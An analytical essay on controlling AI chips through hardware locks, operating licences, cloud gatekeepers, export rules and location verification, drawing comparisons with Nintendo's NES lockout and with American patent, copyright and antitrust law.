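Nvidia has already found a way to earn money from the use of its chips without locking them. In the quarter to July 2026, it began making deals with some AI clouds, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The cloud buys Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia commits to renting capacity from it, typically for six years. The cloud can take that capacity back whenever another customer will pay more. If certain conditions are met, Nvidia then gets a share of what the other customers pay. Its commitments under these deals totalled $36 billion at the end of July.

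Cloud providers' accounts can be used to charge for the use of AI chips, so the chips don't need their own meters. Auditing a few dozen providers is much easier than putting tamper-proof meters on millions of chips.

A vendor might also profit from a toll if computing became more valuable after the sale, because it could raise the rate. But a company about to spend billions of dollars on chips would foresee this and want the rate fixed in the contract, which would remove most of the benefit.

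### What a lock would cost the vendor

Customers who dislike a lock on which software their chips run can buy fewer chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the October quarter. Losing 1 percent of that would reduce sales by about $1.1 billion a quarter and, at the company's overall margin, gross profit by about $800 million. In its July report, Nvidia warned investors that regulation limiting its ability to support other companies' models could have a material effect on its business.

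In a January 2024 report, CNAS suggested that the US government give chip makers a commercial reason to build the lock by offering them "advance export market commitments", which are promises of future access to foreign markets for chips with specified security features. This wouldn't require public spending.

The proposal depends on foreign governments allowing the chips in. China has let in few of the H200s that Washington licensed, and Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips there in its forecast for the quarter to January, according to secwatch.observer. The proposal might work better for sales to the Gulf or South-East Asia, where governments want American chips and Washington worries about smuggling.

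### A few very large buyers

Nintendo's buyers were households, none of which mattered individually to its business. Individual retailers mattered more, but Nintendo could still afford to stop supplying Ames, a retailer that bought about $10 million of its goods a year.

Nvidia's customers are much bigger than those of console makers. In the first half of its current financial year, three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of its revenue. Some direct customers assemble servers for other companies, so these three may not be the ones that use the chips. In the July quarter, one direct customer accounted for 16 percent of revenue, or about $15 billion. Sales were similarly concentrated in the year to January 2026, when two customers made up 36 percent. The largest cloud and internet companies together bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data-centre products Nvidia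 sold in the October quarter.

A vendor in that position can't dictate terms as Nintendo did. If it told its largest customer to submit training runs for approval, the customer could threaten to move its $15 billion in quarterly spending to an available alternative.

Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, are the clearest alternative to Nvidia's. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equals that of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice the previous quarter's total.

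For years, outsiders could only rent Google's AI chips, called TPUs, from Google. By July 2026, Google had begun selling TPUs for use on customers' own sites, though it still kept most of them (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Meta was one of the first buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. In October, *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reported three more moves within two days: OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them, and Anthropic disclosed about $400 billion of computing commitments tied to them.

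Nvidia is still far ahead in sales. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell $84 billion of TPUs directly to customers in 2027 (Jeong Seung-pil, iNews24, 2026). Nvidia's data-centre business brings in more than that each quarter. But Google also uses TPUs itself and rents them out, so the sales gap understates the threat to Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft have their own chips, Trainium and Maia. In China, Huawei's chips already run models from DeepSeek, a leading lab there, and a lock on American chips would give Chinese developers one more reason to prefer Huawei's.

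Developers have to adapt programs written for Nvidia's CUDA before running them on another company's chips. That work may be enough to keep a small company with Nvidia, but the companies that do the largest training runs have the engineers for it, and Anthropic and Google already train on TPUs.

Nvidia has been paying to keep customers. In August it agreed to guarantee part of the lease and power payments for a data-centre campus in Ohio, up to $105 billion. In return, the campus will host only Nvidia's computing hardware, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases to OpenAI. Publishers gave Nintendo two years of exclusivity without payment because they had no better place to sell their games. Nvidia's deal also leaves OpenAI free to use other chips elsewhere, and OpenAI announced its plan to buy TPUs two months later.

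Nintendo's dominance didn't last, and by 1991 Sega's Genesis was outselling the Super Nintendo four to one, according to *PONG*. But competition did not get rid of locks. Sega used one too and charged publishers much the same royalties. Every console maker wanted those royalties, so it had a reason to keep a lock whatever its rivals did. No chip vendor has that reason, and if one added a lock by itself, the others would gain by leaving it out. A lock on AI chips would therefore probably have to come from a law or an agreement that covered all vendors.

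### Who would attack the lock

Tamper resistance matters much more for AI chips than for game consoles because breaking the lock is worth far more money. A family that got around Nintendo's lock could save the price of a few games. A smuggler with 10,000 locked chips that cost $30,000 each has $300 million of hardware that won't run. Spending $30 million on a laboratory and engineers to unlock the chips would add only a tenth to the smuggler's cost, if the method worked on all of them.

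CNAS distinguishes three settings for chip controls, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. Nintendo faced mostly the first two. Its customers had no particular wish to defeat the lock, and Atari Games worked on the Rabbit chip in secret until it was ready to sell. A government that has taken possession of foreign chips may not need to hide its attempts to defeat their controls, and it could not be sued in a US court as Atari Games was.

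A failure of the controls could also do more harm. Each unlicensed game cost Nintendo only that game's royalties, whereas a single unlocked cluster could produce a dangerous model whose weights then spread widely.

The one clear advantage a chip gatekeeper has over Nintendo is that large clusters are hard to hide. There were 28 million NES consoles about three years after the American launch, and Nintendo could not look inside them. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the chips alone draw 70 megawatts, so the cluster needs a large building and electricity connection. Inspectors can visit it if they know the address. This advantage is much weaker for small clusters, which matter for fine-tuning.

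### Are cloud companies closer to Nintendo?

A cloud company owns its machines, rents them by the hour and can turn customers away. In some ways this gives it more control than Nintendo had, because Nintendo sold its consoles and then had to control them from a distance. Cloud customers never touch the chip, so they can't break open its enclosure, and the company doesn't need a special lock. The company already charges for usage by renting by the hour.

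A cloud provider can refuse to host a customer. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, saying it was failing to remove violent posts. The site went offline and returned about a month later with a different host.

Clouds would be weaker gatekeepers than Nintendo was, because a developer refused by one cloud can try another. A publisher that Nintendo refused had almost nowhere else to go in the American console market. The number of clouds is also growing. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the October quarter, and its revenue-sharing deals are designed to help more AI clouds get started. Unless all clouds followed the same rules, the least careful one would get the customers that the others refused.

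Nvidia could in principle write rules into those deals. A cloud that depends on Nvidia for its chips and for a guaranteed tenant would find it hard to reject a clause requiring it to report or refuse certain training runs. Such a clause would be closer to Nintendo's licence than any lock on the chip would be, although Nvidia would again be giving up business to enforce it.

The 2023 executive order that required American developers to report large training runs also required American cloud companies to report runs above the same size by foreign customers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have argued for CNAS that America should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them. A cloud company can cut off a customer without any new hardware, while a chip seller would need the licences and sealed boxes that engineers are still developing.

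Cloud companies have mixed incentives to refuse a run. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours at peak speed, which at $1.22 an hour comes to $34 million for the chips alone. Refusing one is expensive if the chips would then sit idle, but costs little while chips are scarce, because another customer will probably take them. A cloud company also risks its reputation if people learn that it hosted something terrible, while a chip vendor can more easily blame the buyer.

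Content is harder to judge on AI chips than on consoles. Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' data, and the H100's protected mode is partly meant to stop them from doing so. They may still recognise training without seeing the data, but they can't tell what the model is being trained to do.

The biggest cloud providers also compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic while selling its own Gemini models, and if it had the power to approve training runs, it would be deciding how fast a rival could develop new models. Nintendo had the same conflict of interest when it divided scarce memory chips between its own games and those of its licensees.

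The largest developers may not need a cloud company. Under the Ohio leases, OpenAI will be the tenant of the data centres, so there may be no separate cloud company that could refuse a job. Google trains Gemini on its own chips in its own buildings, so if cloud companies were the gatekeepers, Google would be approving its own training runs.

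## Who would hold the key, and what law would back it?

The signer of an operating licence could be the chip's vendor, one government, an international body, or a group whose members must all agree. The choice matters more than it did for the NES because the signer could disable chips already in use. Nintendo could keep a game out of the shops but could not switch off a console in somebody's home.

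Someone must also hold the key that signs the chip's firmware. If the firmware checks the licences, a government that signed them would still depend on the vendor unless it also controlled or shared the firmware key.

### A single holder

The vendor could start soonest. Nvidia already signs the firmware for its chips and wouldn't need a treaty or a new agency. But few people who want licences for safety reasons want a vendor to issue them. The clearest proposal for vendor licensing, the forum scheme in which Nvidia would sell computing credit, was mainly about money. CNAS's January 2024 report allowed for either a manufacturer or a regulator to issue licences, while Petrie advised against leaving the decision to chip makers. Nvidia publishes its own AI models and has invested in several AI developers, so it would be approving work that competes with its own models and investments. The 2024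 opinion piece *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* lists commercial control as a danger alongside government surveillance.

A government has a stronger claim to hold the key because it can make one rule for every vendor and its courts can review what it does. American proposals for operating licences mostly give the decision to the US government, as a way of enforcing export controls.

The 2024 opinion piece warns that a government could come to use the key for more than its original purpose. It gives the example of facial recognition, which police can adopt to find missing children and end up using for mass surveillance. A government might likewise begin by using the key against smuggled chips, then use it to shut down computing it found inconvenient or to help companies it favoured. Foreign buyers would also worry about depending on Washington's goodwill, as a bank in the Gulf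 would each time its licences ran out.

An international body would address that worry, and it might persuade rival governments to accept limits they would not accept from each other. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want a global regime of this kind. Petrie and colleagues expect states would need a body to oversee the system and keep a register of powerful chips. But they think it would be extremely difficult to create one that all the major powers trusted, which is one reason they want the hardware to serve as the trusted third party.

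If an international body held the key, its strongest members could take control of it, and a company wrongly refused approval might have no court to turn to. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such proposals, inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds. It cannot shut down a reactor, so an agency that could switch off data centres would have a power the IAEA lacks.

### Several signatures

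Cryptographers can split a signing key among several holders so that a set number of them must act together to sign and none ever has the whole key. Suppose there are five holders, each with a 2 percent chance per year of having its share stolen and each unreachable 1 percent of the time.

| Holders who must sign | Chance in a year that a thief can sign | Share of time when nobody can get a licence |
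|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| 3 of 5 | About 1 in 13,000 | About 1 part in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | About 1 in 300 million | 4.9 percent |

Requiring three of the five holders is safer on both counts than relying on one. The figures apply only if the holders fail independently, which they would not if they all used the same flawed software. The figures also leave out deliberate refusals.

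If all five key holders must sign before a chip may run, any one of them can stop every chip. Plan A, the proposed US–Chinese agreement, would eventually give each government this power so that neither could cheat without losing its computing. The same power would let Beijing halt American data centres during a trade dispute, or let Washington halt Chinese ones. If all five must instead sign to change the rules, the existing rules stay in force when they disagree, and no holder can threaten the others by refusing to sign.

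FlexHEG, the secure processor design, leaves this choice open. Its designers say that anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set rules. For an international agreement, they suggest that certain key states, or a large majority of members, sign each change. But if the chips required regular firmware updates and the states disagreed for long enough to miss one, every chip would stop unless a smaller group could renew the old rules unchanged.

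Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main protection against this is that several major states would have to agree. That requirement protects those states from one another, but it does much less for a small country or a company that all of them want to restrain.

They also used a simple game-theory model to ask whether states would stay in such an agreement. In the model, the agreement is stable if the other states would catch a defector early enough to limit its chance of winning the AI race to 75 percent, if states put the risk of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race at 10 percent or more, and if they think winning is at most about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. These figures fit a short calculation in which the agreement is worth 1 and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. A defector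 then expects 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so cheating is worth almost the same as complying. With the other figures unchanged, a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent would expect 1.10 and would gain by leaving. Any state that makes its own chips could leave by producing ones without the device.

### Rules for everyone, or permission for each

FlexHEG's designers separate binding commitments, which apply automatically, from discretionary mechanisms such as operating licences. For example, the chips could themselves apply a rule that allows any training run below 10^25 operations, so no authority would receive requests or be able to delay them. Under a licensing system, the authority decides each request and can refuse one company what it allows another, much as Nintendo could when it divided scarce memory chips among its licensees.

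From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues for uniform limits on the grounds that a count of operations treats all companies alike, whereas a licensing agency tends towards double standards that help established companies and hurt start-ups. Defenders of discretion can reply that an authority, unlike a chip, can take into account who is applying.

A rule can also be unfair. A signed update could introduce a rule overnight that barred runs above 10^25 operations at a particular address, which would in effect refuse whoever ran chips there. Users would therefore need to see each update before their chips installed it. The FlexHEG proposal calls for the whole design to be open source and auditable. It also suggests that discretionary decisions should be verifiable, and it includes a category of irrevocably allowed workloads that even the key holders could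 not block.

### What the vendor keeps after a sale

American law lets a vendor put conditions on a chip, but it keeps much less control once it has sold the chip.

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a cloud company promises not to run unapproved training jobs and then sells its old chips, the promise does not bind the buyer. Vendors partly avoid this problem by selling the chip and licensing the software, as Nvidia does with its drivers. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a customer who receives software under sufficiently strict terms is a licensee, not an owner, and so cannot freely resell the copy. But in *MDY v. Blizzard*, also in 2010, the same court held that a customer who broke a game company's ban on automated players had breached a contract, not infringed copyright. A ban on unapproved training runs would probably work the same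 way, so the vendor would have to prove its financial loss from the breach. Nvidia would struggle to do so if the run had increased its chip sales.

Patents don't help after a sale either. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), Lexmark had sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and not pass them on. Impression Products bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and sold them. The Supreme Court held that a patent holder's rights in an article end when it sells the article, whatever conditions it attaches and wherever in the world the sale takes place, a rule known as patent exhaustion. Lexmark could still sue its own customers for breach of contract, but it couldn't sue Impression Products for patent infringement.

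The Court had already applied exhaustion to computer chips in *Quanta v. LG* (2008). LG had licensed patents to Intel, and a computer maker combined Intel's chips with other companies' parts in ways LG said the licence didn't cover. LG lost because Intel's authorised sale of the chips had ended LG's patent rights in them.

Exhaustion prevents a vendor from suing a chip's owner under patent law for using the chip without permission, but it doesn't prevent the vendor from building a lock. It also covers only the article sold, so a company that made a substitute for a patented lock could still infringe, as Atari Games did with its Rabbit chip. Because exhaustion follows a sale, a vendor that leased its chips would keep more of its rights.

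The 1998 ban on circumvention fits AI chips badly, because it protects access to copyrighted works, while an operating licence controls whether a chip does arithmetic. Under copyright law, a chip's owner does not need the vendor's permission to use the owner's own training program. Lexmark's claim over its printer check failed for much the same reason. In 2004, another court rejected a similar claim over garage-door openers, reasoning that the ban applies only where the access has some connection to copyright infringement.

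A vendor would have a stronger case if removing the lock meant decrypting its firmware, since firmware is a copyrighted program. *MDY v. Blizzard* would also help, because the court held that the ban on circumvention can apply even without any connection to infringement. Appeals courts disagree on that point, and no court has decided a case about a lock on an AI chip.

### When the vendor approves its rivals

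Antitrust law lets a dominant company set rules but forbids it from keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals. A vendor that approved training runs would face the most antitrust risk if it refused a developer whose models competed with its own.

In *Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), independent companies that repaired Kodak's copiers sued because Kodak had stopped selling them parts. The Supreme Court let the case go to trial even though it assumed Kodak had no special power in the market for new copiers. Kodak might still have had power over customers who already owned its machines, because they could not easily switch. A developer with a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and years of CUDA code could make a similar argument, though it would be weaker if Nvidia had disclosed the lock before the sale.

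Apple's experience is more encouraging for a vendor. In 2023 an appeals court largely upheld Apple's control over which apps run on the iPhone, and accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons for it. But Google lost a jury trial over its app store later that year. A vendor would be in the strongest position if it put its safety criteria in writing and applied them to its own models too.

A vendor that adopted a lock alone would lose customers to the others, so the vendors would want to act together. But an agreement among competitors to refuse certain customers is among the riskiest things they could do under antitrust law. Congress could remove that risk by requiring every vendor to install the lock. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors.

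### Export controls

Export law applies without the vendor's consent. It covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, so it can still apply to a chip after several changes of owner. The government can also attach conditions to an export licence, so in principle it could require a lock.

In March 2026 the Commerce Department drafted rules that would require US government permission for nearly all AI chip exports, to any country. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that this would let the government decide whether other countries could build AI facilities, and on what terms. Officials might still have changed the draft substantially or dropped it.

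The rule that took effect on 19 November is much narrower. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, presented this as a way to stop customers from getting round restrictions by renting chips in a third country.

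The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 is rated at roughly 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the limit. At their theoretical peak, those chips could finish a run of 10^24 operations in 15 days but would need more than four years for 10^26. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after buying its chips also needs a licence, even if its owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get one.

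This is as close as current American law comes to a rule about who may use a chip for AI, and it doesn't require a lock on the chip. But it applies according to the customer's nationality and the amount of computing, whatever the workload, so it doesn't cover an American developer using chips in Texas. Its legal basis may also be open to challenge, since Morrison Foerster calls some of its claims about earlier data-centre arrangements contestable, and Nvidia has asked Congress to authorise the remote-access rules by statute.

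### The dispute over kill switches

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, the weakened chip that Washington had just decided to let the company sell again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials also warned the company against adding tracking features. A proposal for a lock was enough to make a foreign buyer suspicious before any vendor had built one.

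A few days later Nvidia published a statement against kill switches. Export Compliance Daily covered it on 7 August in *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia argued that built-in controls create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could use. It cited the serious flaws researchers had found in the Clipper chip's back-door system, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. It also noted that its processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems.

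CNAS had answered part of this in January 2024, arguing that controls on chips need neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure back doors. An operating licence that the buyer knows about, and that reveals nothing about the buyer's data, is quite different from the Clipper chip. Most proposals also cover only data-centre chips, so they would not affect scanners. But even when the buyer knows about the licence, someone else can still stop the chip, as a dealer with a remote control could stop a driver's car, and a thief who stole the key could stop many chips at once.

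Lennart Heim, a researcher who favours governing AI through computing power, was also cautious in 2024. He argued that policymakers should first work out what they wanted to control and whether hardware was the right means, because owners might bypass the mechanisms and the new chips would take years to spread. The November rule partly supports his view, since it regulates rented chips through paperwork rather than hardware.

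Plan A brought the argument to a wider public in 2026. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated that its rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to about the 95th. A chip expert he consulted put the starting point at the 20th percentile but also ended at about the 95th. Alexander conceded that a larger danger is that a government might adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban on training new open-weight models, and omit those meant to spread it, such as a requirement that companies publish their research.

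Some readers of Astral Codex Ten were more worried about their own computers. One feared digital locks that would control what he could run at home. Another predicted that a threshold would be lowered over time. Chip makers would design a chip just below the limit, it would become the cheapest way to train AI, and regulators would then extend the rules well past it so they wouldn't have to do so again. Others replied that AI chips differ measurably from gaming cards, which is true today, and that the law draws arbitrary lines all the time. But Alexander reports that Plan A allows for redesigning consumer chips or limiting their production if output heads towards twice its current level, so the readers' fear has some basis in the plan.

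### Checking where chips are

Congress is much closer to requiring location verification for chips than to requiring permission to use them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would accept facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip as evidence of a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

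The signal method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal can travel farther than that and back in the time. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Network delay can only make a chip look farther away, so an owner can't cheat by adding it. The owner could cheat by extracting the chip's private key and putting it in a computer near the server.

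*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Hong Kong from Shenzhen.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

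On 30 November Nvidia went some way towards doing this without a law. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require AI clouds outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its free software for verifying the location and identity of its chips. The software monitors more than 100,000 chips, a small share of those Nvidia has sold, and Voltgrid News found no start date for the requirement. Cloud providers must join the programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

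NVIDIA originally described the software as "opt-in", and in its 2025 statement it had defended software tools on the ground that customers chose them. The new requirement gives up part of that position. It relies on the kind of power Nintendo had over its licensees, who also risked losing their supply of scarce products. Customers may not resist much. A sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that his firm would gladly install the tool if it helped them get chips.

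By 4 December the Chip Security Act had cleared the last obstacle to its inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the act would require Commerce to order either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Neither measure would stop a chip from working.

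### Controlling models instead of chips

The US government has already stopped the release of AI models without using controls on chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The government allowed them back on 1 July. Alexander says that officials feared people would use Claude Fable for hacking and terrorism, and relented after Anthropic promised more safeguards. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

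An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to Lawfare's analysis, the result amounts to licensing in practice. The framework resembles Nintendo's review of finished games more than any chip proposal does, but Nintendo's later contracts told publishers what it would check and promised reasons for a rejection. The Information (November 2026), in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, reported that officials would not disclose how the government's framework works.

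The government's legal authority over models is also less settled than its authority over chips. The November rule formally removed the January 2025 export classification for model weights, which the administration had said it would not enforce. Commerce still has discretion to impose licence requirements on a particular company by letter, without writing a general rule.

Withdrawal worked because Anthropic is an American company and its customers reach its models over the internet. It would not work on weights that anyone can download. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) lists Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies already using such models. The chairs called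 this use a security risk and said removing the models later would take years.

A rule on federal contracts would leave most of those companies free to carry on. Alexander doubts even a ban on American companies serving Chinese open models would be very effective, but thinks a Chinese ban on producing them would be. A government with a licensing key could go further than the chairs propose by refusing to sign any job whose weights matched a Chinese model's fingerprint. The ban would then reach every company whose chips had the lock, including those that do no work for the government.
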